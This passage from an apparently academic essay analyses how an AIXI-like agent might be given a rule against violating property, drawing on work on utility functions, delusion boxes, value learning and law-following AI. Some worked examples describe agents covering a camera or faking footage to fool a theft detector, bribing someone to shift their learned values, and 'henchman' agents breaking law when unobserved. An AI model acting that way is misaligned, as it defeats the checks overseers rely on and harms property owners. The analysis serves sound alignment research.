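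With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\neg$ for "not", the function is

$$V(\omega) = 1 \quad\text{if, for some } i, x, t \text{ and } u \text{ in } \omega,\quad O \wedge T \wedge \neg C \wedge B,$$

and 0 otherwise. Five apples are enough to find its weak points.

| Apple | Grocer owns it | Agent takes or uses it | Grocer consents | Agent brings it about | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from the grocer | until the sale | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
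| Stolen from the grocer | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Borrowed and returned | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Bought from a thief | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Taken to save a life | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |

V handles the purchase correctly only if it checks the current owner at each event. By the time the agent eats the apple, the grocer has exercised his power to sell it and no longer has a claim to it. If V relied on a list of owners from that morning, it would count eating anything bought since then as theft.

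Suppose the agent borrows an apple from a grocer to paint a picture of it and is due to return it by Friday. The grocer has agreed to the agent displaying the apple, not eating it, so $C$ has to cover particular uses, much as Honoré separates using a thing from consuming it. $C$ also needs an expiry date. If the agent still has the apple on Saturday, it has kept the apple without consent but has done nothing new. $T$ therefore has to include keeping, because if it covers only the moment when a thing changes hands, the agent can keep anything it borrows.

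The apple from the thief raises the question of whether V should excuse violations the agent didn't know about. The agent pays a stranger the full price, unaware that the stranger stole the apple an hour ago. The thief had no power to sell it, so on the plain rule it still belongs to the grocer, although some legal systems protect honest buyers in certain cases. If V excuses ignorance, an agent that maximises under the rule has a reason not to ask where the apple came from, because it would lose its excuse if it found out. If V counts the violation regardless of what the agent knew, an agent that thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of theft expects 0.05 violations from buying, and it can reduce that number by checking. The strict rule therefore suits this kind of agent better, even though it might seem unfair to an honest human buyer.

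In the last case, a diabetic customer is about to faint from low blood sugar, the grocer is away, and the agent hands the customer an apple. V returns 1, as it does for the theft, because the two rows have the same entries. Most people would want the agent to act. Jeremy Waldron, in an essay in the same collection as Hohfeld's article, traces this thought to Thomas Aquinas, who held that no human division of resources can prevail over the needs of the destitute, and also finds it in John Locke. A designer can add an exception for need to V, but the exception has to specify whose needs count, since the agent itself can nearly always use more resources. Alternatively, the designer can leave V at 1 and let a life outweigh a violation. A rule that treated the apple as free would be hard to justify, and this second approach at least records that someone owes the grocer for it.

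Use and causation are harder to define than they appear in the apple example. If the agent copies the grocer's secret cider recipe, the grocer still has it, so $T$ cannot simply mean that the owner loses something. It also cannot mean that the owner ends up worse off, because a cheaper shop across the street draws customers away from the grocer, and he has no claim to them.

The obvious test of causation, whether the owner would have suffered the loss if the agent had done nothing, fails in two ways. If a thief was about to pocket the same apple, the grocer would have lost it anyway, so an agent that takes it first does not count as causing the loss. The test also makes an agent a cause of a burglary if it sold a ladder to a man who turned out to be the burglar. Limiting $B$ to what the agent does with its own limbs solves both problems, but an agent could then pay a boy to fetch the apple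 without breaking the rule. If V is to work as a side constraint, a limit on the agent's own conduct, $B$ must leave out thefts that the agent merely failed to prevent.

### The same ending after different histories

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they came to have it. They are entitled to something if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. Where past holdings arose unjustly, a further principle governs how to correct the injustice.

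V must score histories, because a purchase and a theft can end in the same state. The agent might buy an apple for a coin, or it might take the apple while the grocer isn't looking, and a passer-by might later drop a coin that ends up in the grocer's till. Either way, the agent has the apple and the coin is in the till. A function that depended only on the final state would give both histories the same value, so it would misclassify either the purchase or the theft. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model cares only about the final state of each region, so no choice of weights in that model could express a rule of property.

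A function of the final state could score the traces of the past that real states contain, such as receipts, camera footage and the grocer's memory, but an agent that could forge a receipt would satisfy it. The designer could instead add to the state a complete ledger that the agent cannot alter, but scoring that ledger amounts to scoring histories.

On Nozick's account, ownership is recursive. The grocer owns the apple today because he owned it yesterday and has not parted with it, and he owned it in the first place because he got it from a farmer who owned it. The chain has to start somewhere, and philosophers disagree about where. Waldron's survey contrasts Locke, who thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them, with Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, who thought that there was no property until a state or a convention created it. The choice of starting point affects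 what an agent could take. Locke doubted that hunters and nomads owned the land they roamed over, so an agent that followed Locke could fence that land off without V ever returning 1.

A designer might avoid the dispute by having the agent treat whatever people hold on the day it is switched on as their property. This rule is simple, and for most apples it would do no harm. But it would make a thief the owner of what he stole the day before, and it would cancel every older claim for the return of stolen land.

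Even a correct V doesn't protect things that nobody owns. Locke thought that people who took from the common stock should leave "enough and as good" for others. Without such a clause, an agent that never violated anyone's property could claim every wild apple tree and every unclaimed patch of sunlight before anyone else did.

### Promises, and the exchange of April 2008

Most of these histories depend on something someone said, such as the grocer's "yes" to a price. Byrne Hobart went further in the exchange with Freeman on the SL4 list, writing that a property right "all compiles down to mutual agreements" and that the abstract word only makes the agreements easier to talk about. He added that if nobody could make promises about the future, there could be no governments, and most forms of anarchism would fail too.

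Freeman accepted that agreements would be enough, though he thought it would be clumsy to list all the agreements behind a single property right. But his scheme contained no statements, so it could not specify commitments or rules, which he also regarded as verbal behaviour. That left something close to act utilitarianism, in which the AI does whatever is best for people case by case, with an added aversion to conflict. He had tried for a while to specify verbal behaviour with something resembling AIXI and "got nowhere".

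He thought such an AI might still keep its word, either because it looked far enough ahead for the long-term consequences of keeping agreements to matter, or because it cared about the people relying on it. But he also imagined it dropping a commitment to feed a hungry methamphetamine addict if something else seemed more important. He noticed that an addict who had traded his food money for drugs would look to the AI like someone who didn't much care about eating, so the AI would probably make no special effort to feed him. Ownership is supposed to spare people this kind of calculation, so that the grocer keeps his apples whether or not anyone thinks he needs them.

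I think this is a weaker objection to a built-in rule than it might seem, because an agent can respect agreements without being able to make them. The grocer's claim against a stranger does not depend on the stranger having promised him anything. V has to reflect the fact that the farmer sold him the apples, and that sale is an event in $\omega$ like any other. A promise is already in the past when it falls due, which is a serious problem for an agent that counts only future rewards. It is less of a problem for V, which can take the old promise into account when it scores the new act.

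The exchange is a bigger problem for the consent part of V. People usually consent in words, so a designer who cannot specify what counts as saying yes cannot specify $C$. For example, suppose the grocer hands over his apples on the agent's promise to pay on Friday. The apples now belong to the agent, and the grocer has only a claim to payment. Under a rule that covered property alone, an agent could buy the entire shop on credit, never pay, and keep V at 0. To close this gap, V must exclude consent that the agent obtained with a false promise, which requires a definition of a promise.

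Freeman could not write one. A designer today could use a language model to classify what counts as a promise or a yes, which was hardly an option in 2008, but V would then be only as reliable as the model's classifications.

### Teaching the rule to a robot

A designer can have people teach the rule instead of writing all of it in advance. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that does this on Baxter, a robot that handles objects on a table. The system stores general rules ("forbid throwing away anything that someone owns"), permissions and bans for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things jointly. If the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule against throwing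 away owned things applies to the wallet with strength 0.75. The robot doesn't throw the wallet away if that strength exceeds a threshold the user sets.

The robot learns from instructions and corrections. When someone tells it "No Baxter, that's mine!", it records a claim of ownership, a ban on what it was doing to that object, and a general rule. It also uses separate examples of what people allow and forbid to search for a rule that covers the forbidden cases and as few of the allowed ones as possible. It guesses the owners of other objects from their position and colour and from how recently each person handled them. If someone stops it from throwing an object away, and its only rule against doing so concerns owned objects, it infers that the object has an owner.

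Tan and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. The other five blocks were unowned. The system had to learn three rules: not to throw away anyone's block, not to pick up the second person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. The figures below show how often the learned rules correctly classified an action as allowed or forbidden, averaged over 100 trials. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3 per cent.

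| Share of permissions the system received | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

With less information, the system often learned rules that differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even where they gave the right answer. In a separate test, it had to clear the table without knowing any of the rules, and a simulated teacher corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, whether the task was to collect the blocks or to throw them away. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 mistakes when collecting them and 15 when throwing them away. That is fast learning from 20 examples, but some of those mistakes were attempts to do something forbidden, and a teacher has to be there to stop them. This is a much more serious burden when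 the objects are irreplaceable than when they are blocks.

In a video demonstration, the Baxter robot refused a second user's request to throw away an object that it believed belonged to the first. The second user then claimed to be the object's only owner, and Baxter threw it away. The system has no record of how anyone came to own anything, so it cannot distinguish someone who has bought an object from someone who falsely claims to own it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot represent borrowing and learns only rules about its own actions. The robot does not plan for reward as AIXI does. It checks its rules before it acts, so the experiment does not test what an agent would do if it could gain something by exploiting a gap in its rules.

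### Pointing the agent to the law

Courts and legislatures have long dealt with sales of stolen goods, overdue loans and emergencies. A designer could therefore tell the agent to obey the law instead of building rules for these cases into V. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI* for AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They reject the older idea of translating a few laws into computer code. AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so future agents should be able to find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

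O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principal loyally and break the law whenever that helps the principal and they think they can get away with it. A good henchman avoids crimes that would expose its principal to liability, so in effect it has expedient respect for property on its principal's behalf. They think there may be a market for henchmen by default. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and to require designs that reliably comply in high-stakes settings. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi rely instead on the AI's own interest in the property system.

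O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws such agents should follow, but they give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs. Their proposal also allows an agent to take some legal risks. They find the case for it strongest where AI agents exercise government power, partly because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being held accountable afterwards.

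For property, though, it is hard to follow only the central laws. The ban on theft is among the most central criminal laws, but whether taking something is theft depends on who owns it. Settling that can require the details of a lease or an unpaid invoice. Theft also usually requires a dishonest state of mind, and AIXI has only a plan and a set of probabilities. Someone would have to decide what in the agent counts as intent, or drop the requirement, as with the apple from the thief.

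*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum version of the idea, proposed that AI comply with a defined set of human rules, not with every law. A reader objected that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This is close to Peter's argument that a rule about property would be redundant, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the AI has the preferences right. O'Keefe and colleagues also prefer law because, in a democracy, it has a legitimacy that a developer's own choice of values lacks.

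Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal models for an actor that has duties but is not a full legal person, and questions whether developers can technically align an AI with the law. In August 2025 more than forty scholars, mainly from law and computer science, met to work on the research agenda for law-following AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

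A designer who points an agent to the law also has to choose between the law as it stands on a certain day and the law as it stands at the time of each act. A fixed version goes out of date, while the current law can change in the agent's favour, and a capable agent may be able to help cause such a change. If it persuades a legislature to transfer the orchards to it, picking the apples is no longer a breach.

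Knowing the law would not make AIXI obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law", a phrase they borrow from Samir Chopra and Laurence White. AIXI's formula doesn't provide that motivation, so the designer still has to build V into the formula, whether V comes from a philosopher, a teacher or a statute book.

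## Finding owners and takings inside the agent's models

V takes as input a complete course of events in which someone has already identified the people, the apples and the sales. AIXI has only a mixture of programs, and its formula uses each program only for the percepts it outputs. One program might predict the view inside a shop by simulating every atom in the street. Another might predict the same view using compressed arithmetic in which no single variable corresponds to the grocer. Neither program comes with labels, so V cannot return a value until a designer specifies which bits in a program's working memory represent an apple, an owner or a sale.

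### Two programs and one crate

Programs can predict all the same observations for the agent and still differ on whether it steals. Suppose the agent finds an unattended crate of apples by the road with a "free" sign, takes an apple, and never passes that way again.

| | Program F | Program G |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the sign | the grocer | a prankster, while the grocer was at lunch |
| What the agent sees | crate, sign, apple in its hand | crate, sign, apple in its hand |
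| Length | 100 bits | 103 bits |
| Posterior | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| V for taking an apple | 0 | 1 |

Under the strict rule, which does not excuse ignorance, the agent should expect one ninth of a violation from taking the apple. AIXI cannot calculate that number because its formula adds the weights of F and G together when their percepts match. Learning doesn't help either, because F and G would print different percepts only if the agent waited for the grocer and asked him.

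An agent that minded violations would wait. Suppose it counts a violation as a loss of 20 units of reward and loses nothing by waiting. Taking the apple at once is then worth 10 − 20/9, or about 7.8. If the agent asks first, it gets a free apple in F and buys one for a net 9 in G, which averages about 9.9. Plain AIXI gets 10 by taking the apple and never asks. The crate is therefore a fair test of any repair to the formula, because the repaired agent ought to wait for the grocer.

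### Scoring what the agent sees

The smallest repair leaves the programs alone and changes only what the agent maximises. Anja Heinisch proposed it in *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. She replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over histories. Since $U$ already stands for the Turing machine, call the utility function $S$. The bracket in AIXI's formula then becomes

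$$S(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m),$$

a single number for the whole record of actions and observations. This helps with property in one respect. Unlike the sum of rewards, $S$ also covers the past, so last week's purchase or promise can affect the score of what the agent does today.

But $S$ must give the same score in F and in G, because the agent's record is the same in both. That would be tolerable if the score reflected a violation of one ninth. For any way of scoring programs, a function of histories leads to exactly the same choices if it gives each history the average score of the programs that fit it, weighted by their posteriors. But to calculate that average, the designer has to look inside every program and decide whether it contains a theft, which is the original problem. A designer who writes $S$ directly is more likely to write a detector, such as an image classifier that returns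 1 when the footage looks like shoplifting.

A detector that reads percepts is only as reliable as those percepts. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied agents that can alter their own inputs. They divided the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets the agent directly modify what it observes. One part of each action goes to the inner environment, and the other is a small program that the box runs on the inner environment's output before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes this output through unchanged.

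They considered four agents, each with a different utility function:

- The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, sets the box to show it the maximum reward forever.
- The goal-seeking agent has a goal that depends only on what it observes. It has the box print the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if that is quicker than achieving the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence.
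- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many world-models as it can. It does not use the box consistently, because a program it wrote itself has little left to teach it.

Ring and Orseau give a threshold above which the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $P$ be the probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward without it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. An agent that averages 0.9 without the box switches by the time it is about 91 per cent sure that the box exists. They assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure, and they present most of this as arguments, not complete proofs.

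A theft detector puts the agent in the same position as the goal-seeking agent. Suppose the agent loses 20 units whenever the detector detects a theft, and loses half a unit by hanging a cloth over the camera. Buying an apple is worth 9, taking one in full view is worth −10, and taking one behind the cloth is worth 9.5, so the agent hangs up the cloth and takes the apple. The designer could make the detector fire whenever the picture goes dark, but the agent would then have a reason to play itself old footage of a quiet shop, and an honest agent would be penalized in every power cut.

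Because $S$ also takes actions as input, it could penalise those that lead to the cloth or the footage. Alex Mennen considered this in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) and thought that the instructions not to tamper would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in them. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the problem without such instructions, but this does little to protect the grocer's property, since an agent that seeks surprising observations has a reason to open every crate and read every ledger in the street.

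### Scoring what the program contains

Mennen's own repair starts from the observation that the program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never sees. He therefore moved the utility function inside the sum over programs, so that the right-hand end of the formula becomes

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m} S(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\;2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

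$S$ now takes a program and a series of actions as input. It can run the program, inspect the result and score that program alone. In the crate example, it can penalize a violation in G but not in F, so the agent expects one ninth of a violation and waits for the grocer. Covering the camera with a cloth no longer helps the agent, since any program that correctly predicts the dark picture because of the cloth also contains the missing apple, and $S$ bases its score on the apple. Mennen concluded that such an agent would not fake its inputs.

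That is right if $S$ can find the grocer in every program that fits the history, which is very difficult because programs may represent him in any format. One may represent him as a cloud of particles, and another as a few numbers that it updates in an order no human reader could follow. A search loose enough to find him in all of these programs will also wrongly identify grocers in programs that contain none.

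AIXI also selects programs for how well they predict percepts, not for whether they keep track of owners. A program could predict perfectly while deleting the grocer whenever he is out of view, and V would return 0 in that program because the apples would have no owner. The deletion should usually need extra instructions, which make the program longer and reduce its weight. This gives the grocer some protection, but it depends only on program length, because nothing the agent observes could count against the deletion. The protection is weaker if the agent's world is too complicated for any program in the mixture to reproduce in full. All the surviving programs are then approximations, kept because they predict percepts well, even if they misrepresent the grocer's accounts.

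Mennen's extension to an agent that lives forever creates another difficulty, which affects loans. Suppose the agent gets a utility of $1 - 1/n$ if it first presses a button at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. At every step it can do a little better by waiting, so it never presses the button and ends up with 0. Similarly, suppose that a neighbour lends the agent a ladder without naming a date, and that V counts a violation only if the agent never brings it back. If each extra day with the ladder is worth a little more, the agent always plans to return it later and keeps it forever. Mennen rules out such cases by requiring that when a series of plans approaches a final plan, their scores approach that plan's score. "Return it eventually" does not meet this condition, but "return it by Friday" does, because the agent's actions up to Friday settle whether it has complied.

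Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rigorously formulates a general class of utility functions for AIXI-like agents. The class includes Mennen's utility function and the one Bill Hibbard proposed at about the same time. It is broad enough to include one that respects property, but somebody still has to identify that function.

### Matching a description to a learned model

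Hibbard's proposal makes the search easier by giving $S$ only one program to search. As Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes it, the agent works in two steps. It first uses its history $h$ to find the single most probable model of its environment, $\hat q$. This model may contain chance events and hidden variables, which the agent never observes directly. The agent then averages over the possible histories $z$ of those hidden variables:

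$$S(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \hat q)\; S_{\hat q}(h, z).$$

Nobody knows in advance what variables the learned model will have, so the designer supplies specifications that the agent matches to structures in the model once it has one. A specification for a person might be a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. Hibbard's example of a goal is that John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to locate both John Smith and his health in the model. Until some step $M$, the agent follows a training goal that makes it learn a good model, and then it switches to its proper goal.

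Two toy examples show why such an agent would not use the delusion box. In the simpler one, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, which averages 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it must guess on every step and averages 0.5. In the other example, the score depends on a variable that the agent has to infer from two others it can observe. An agent would also have to infer ownership, so this example is closer to the grocer's case. Hibbard proves that here too the agent would not overwrite its observations. He points out that two examples are not a general proof, and that an agent in a fully predictable environment would stop valuing observation once it had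 an accurate model.

Hibbard's agent might still fail the crate test. If F and G are separate models, the agent keeps F, which is more probable, and discards G. It then ignores the one-in-nine chance of theft and takes the apple without asking. If the agent instead has one model in which the author of the sign is a hidden variable, averaging over $z$ preserves the one-in-nine chance, and the agent waits. Its respect for the grocer's property therefore depends on whether its learning method represents the uncertainty as separate models or as a hidden variable within one model. A designer could avoid this by keeping the full mixture, but the specifications would then again have to match structures in every program.

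If a specification matches nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing, Hibbard says the agent may fail or may keep learning in case a match appears. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this. A confident match to the wrong thing seems more dangerous for property, because the agent goes on to act on it. If the specification for "the grocer" is a photograph of a man in an apron, the agent might match it to the grocer's brother and accept the brother's permission to empty the shop. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard similarly notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer has a more basic problem than self-delusion.

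A designer also has to specify "taking without consent", which is not directly visible. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) warns that an AI told to maximise profits will steal if it can avoid the legal consequences, so its explicit instructions have to include norms such as "do not steal". But he argues that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that AI systems should learn those values statistically.

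### Learning which rule is right

Daniel Dewey had proposed a learner of this general kind in a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*. As LessWrong's article *Value learning* explains, he thought that training an agent on rewards could produce one that maximises rewards at the expense of what people value. His agent resembles AIXI but is uncertain about its own utility function. It has a pool of candidates $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ and a rule that gives the probability of each one in light of the history. It picks the action with the highest value of

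$$\sum_{h} P(h) \sum_i P(S_i \mid h)\, S_i(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over the complete histories that might follow the action, and $P(h)$ is the probability of each.

This approach suits a rule of property because the designer need not settle every dispute beforehand. Suppose apples from an orchard have fallen into the lane. One candidate treats them as free, and another treats them as the orchard owner's. The agent gives each a probability of one half. Gathering the apples earns 10 and a violation subtracts 20, so gathering them is worth 0 on average, and the agent buys apples elsewhere for 9. It can find out later what local people think. In an abstract that Tyler (2011) posted to an online discussion group, Dewey concludes that the design conditions for value learners are "in some ways less demanding" than those for other approaches.

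The designer still has to specify what counts as evidence for a candidate, and a mistake there can let the agent choose its own rule. The formula scores each future by the probabilities the agent would hold in that future. Suppose the designer decides that a villager saying "help yourself" raises the probability of the lenient rule to 0.99. The agent can pay a boy half a unit to say it. Gathering the apples is then worth 10 − 0.5 − 0.2, or 9.3, which beats buying them. The comment thread *Value learners and wireheading* discusses how a learner of Dewey's type might act to shift its own values in this way.

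Uncertainty about the rule does not by itself produce the bribe. An agent that updated correctly would recognise that a boy who says yes for money provides no evidence about who owns the apples, so it would stay at one half and save its half unit. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when the problem arises for certain kinds of agents and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Hibbard's book suggests another defence: judging what happens at one time by the values people hold at a different time. If the agent has to go by what the boy thought before it arrived, it gains nothing by paying him.

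Dewey's candidate utility functions score histories of actions and observations, as Heinisch's function does. If every candidate is a detector, a learner can become certain which one people prefer and still cover the camera. A designer could instead fill the pool with functions of programs, but would then have to find the grocer in each program. Inferring what people want from their behaviour is a large subject, and Freeman's scheme is an early attempt at it.

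### Carrying the rule to a better model

Even if "the grocer's apple" perfectly matches some part of an agent's model, the match may be lost when the agent learns more. Peter de Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology, in his sense, is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model its environment. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, and its goal no longer refers to anything. AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only its percepts, which stay the same when its models change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a designer cares about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

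The method that de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes takes in two models with finitely many hidden states. The designer understands the old model and has assigned a utility to each of its states. The method then looks for a map $\phi$, which gives the probability that state $j$ of the new model corresponds to state $i$ of the old one. The new state inherits the average utility:

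$$S_{\text{new}}(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, S_{\text{old}}(i).$$

The method finds $\phi$ together with a second map, from old states to new ones. It chooses the two maps so that each model approximates the other as closely as possible. Suppose we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total.

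De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent's original model has four cells, and its goal is to be in the one at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found a map that matches each end to the same end and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The agent's goal carries over as hoped, and it walks to the right-hand end of the longer corridor.

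The same map gives a less satisfactory result for a rule about property. Suppose the third of the four old cells belonged to the grocer, so standing there without his consent counted as one violation.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation for standing there | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The map now assigns the fourth cell to the grocer and counts entering the third as about half a trespass. A court would find the boundary by checking the deed, but the map has no access to a deed, so it assigns ownership by how closely each cell mimics the old ones. An agent with enough to gain would enter the third cell and incur only about half the usual penalty for trespassing.

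Ownership is especially hard to carry across in this way, because it often makes no difference to what the agent predicts. Suppose two states in the old model look alike and respond alike to every action, and differ only in whether the apple belongs to the grocer or to nobody. Exchanging them changes none of the predictions, so it does not change the total that de Blanc minimises. The search may therefore return a map that turns the grocer's apple into an abandoned one. Someone could prevent this by including in the model all the evidence of who owns the apple, such as the grocer's complaint or the entry in his ledger. The states would then be distinguishable, but only as far as that evidence is reliable.

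de Blanc does not claim to have solved the general problem. He calls his method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. And it needs a first model that a human being can read, with the utilities already filled in, which plain AIXI never has.

### Whose hand took the apple

V also requires that the agent brought the event about. This has a fairly clear meaning in AIXI's formula, because each program receives the agent's actions through a separate input. One can therefore run program G twice, once with "take" and once with "stand still". If the apple leaves the crate only in the run with "take", the agent's action made the difference. This is the same test of causation that gives wrong answers about the waiting thief and the burglar's ladder, but all its terms are defined.

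The test works because AIXI stands outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist and mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be rewritten by anything in the game. A robot in a shop, by contrast, has a processor, an arm and a power cable that are all objects in the shop. AIXI can learn that an arm has stopped obeying its signals, but it cannot represent a change in how it chooses those signals, because its formula assumes that it will pick every later action by the same standard. If somebody offers to rewrite its code overnight so that it no longer minds theft, AIXI plans for the next day as if it will still mind. Hibbard proves that a self-modifying agent will keep its utility function, but his proof assumes that the environment has no access to the agent's program.

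AIXI's framework also limits how other people can react to the agent. As *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) explains, the environment's response may depend on past events and on the agent's actual decision, but not on its policy. That excludes a grocer who reacts to the agent's source code. Suppose he reads in the code that the agent steals from open crates, so he hires a guard. The agent's policy has caused him to lose the guard's wages, but rerunning the environment program with "stand still" as the action leaves the guard in place, so the test does not detect the loss.

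In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau partly place the agent inside the world. Its code sits in the environment, which can read and change it, but an infinitely fast outside device executes it. They define a "survival agent" that scores 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. This suggests defining "the agent" in V as whatever runs exactly that code. But an agent that changed one unimportant character would then no longer count as the same agent, and could take what it liked. In separate work on memory, Orseau and Ring observe that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. An agent could then break an agreement it no longer has any record of.

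Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to give AIXI a place in its own models. Their "joint AIXI" uses the universal prior to predict actions and percepts as one sequence, so the same program has to explain both. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can, even in a trivial environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the true percepts falls toward zero, which does not happen with ordinary AIXI.

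The result is limited because it requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to defeat the predictor, which joint AIXI might never produce by itself. The universal prior leaves some probability for programs that stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if one rescales its predictions to remove that gap, the joint version learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They do not know whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

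These theorems are about predicting percepts, and none of them determines who took an apple. They matter to V indirectly, because an agent must predict the consequences of its actions to foresee a violation. The construction of joint AIXI matters more directly. Each of its programs also predicts the agent's actions, so an action counts as evidence about which program is true. Suppose the agent thinks a crate is equally likely to be free or the grocer's. In the programs where it is free, the agent takes an apple nine times in ten, and in the others one time in ten. Conditional on taking an apple, the probability that the crate is free rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected violation falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent thus treats its own taking of the apple as evidence that the apple is free. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem, because its programs treat actions as inputs rather than predicting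 them.

Wyeth and Hutter also assess three more sophisticated designs. They think highly of reflective AIXI, a design by Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor that uses a reflective oracle to consider worlds with agents as powerful as itself. Its main limitation is that it still has unbounded computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and it plans only one step ahead. It assumes that the agent and the environment are independent, which is doubtful for a robot whose processor overheats when the shop gets too hot. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedding goes furthest in making the agent part of its environment. In its most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits on the same tape as the rest of the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem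 of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. This design also makes matters worse for V, because there is no longer a separate input that identifies the agent's actions.

Reflective AIXI seems best suited to a rule about the agent's own conduct. Its world-models can contain a machine that reasons as it does, so the designer could define the agent's takings as those that follow from that machine's output. But if the same program runs two robots in two shops, both fit the description, and each would be responsible for what the other takes. The designer could instead list the hardware whose movements count as the agent's, by serial number if necessary. This separates the two robots, but it leaves out any arm the agent builds after the list is made.

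## Places where the constraint can enter the formula

Even if V is correct and the agent can apply it to every program in its mixture, V has no effect on the agent's behaviour until the designer puts it somewhere in AIXI's formula. It can go in at least five places, and these can lead the agent to different choices even over a single apple.

The formulas are easiest to compare if the agent chooses a whole policy at once. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Let $w_q$ be the posterior weight of program $q$, $R_q(\pi)$ the total reward that $q$ outputs if the agent follows $\pi$, and $\omega_{q,\pi}$ the course of events that $q$ then contains. The agent's expected reward and its probability of a violation are

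$$R(\pi) = \sum_q w_q\,R_q(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(\pi) = \sum_q w_q\,V(\omega_{q,\pi}).$$

Plain AIXI picks the policy with the highest $R(\pi)$ and ignores $v(\pi)$. The alternatives are as follows.

| Where V enters | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Penalty | the policy with the highest $R(\pi) - \lambda\,v(\pi)$ |
| Utility function over histories | the policy with the highest $\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,S(h)$ |
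| Filter on actions | the action with the highest expected reward among those with $v(a) \le t$ |
| Chance constraint | the policy with the highest $R(\pi)$ among those with $v(\pi) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Prior | the policy with the highest $\sum_q w'_q\,R_q(\pi)$ |

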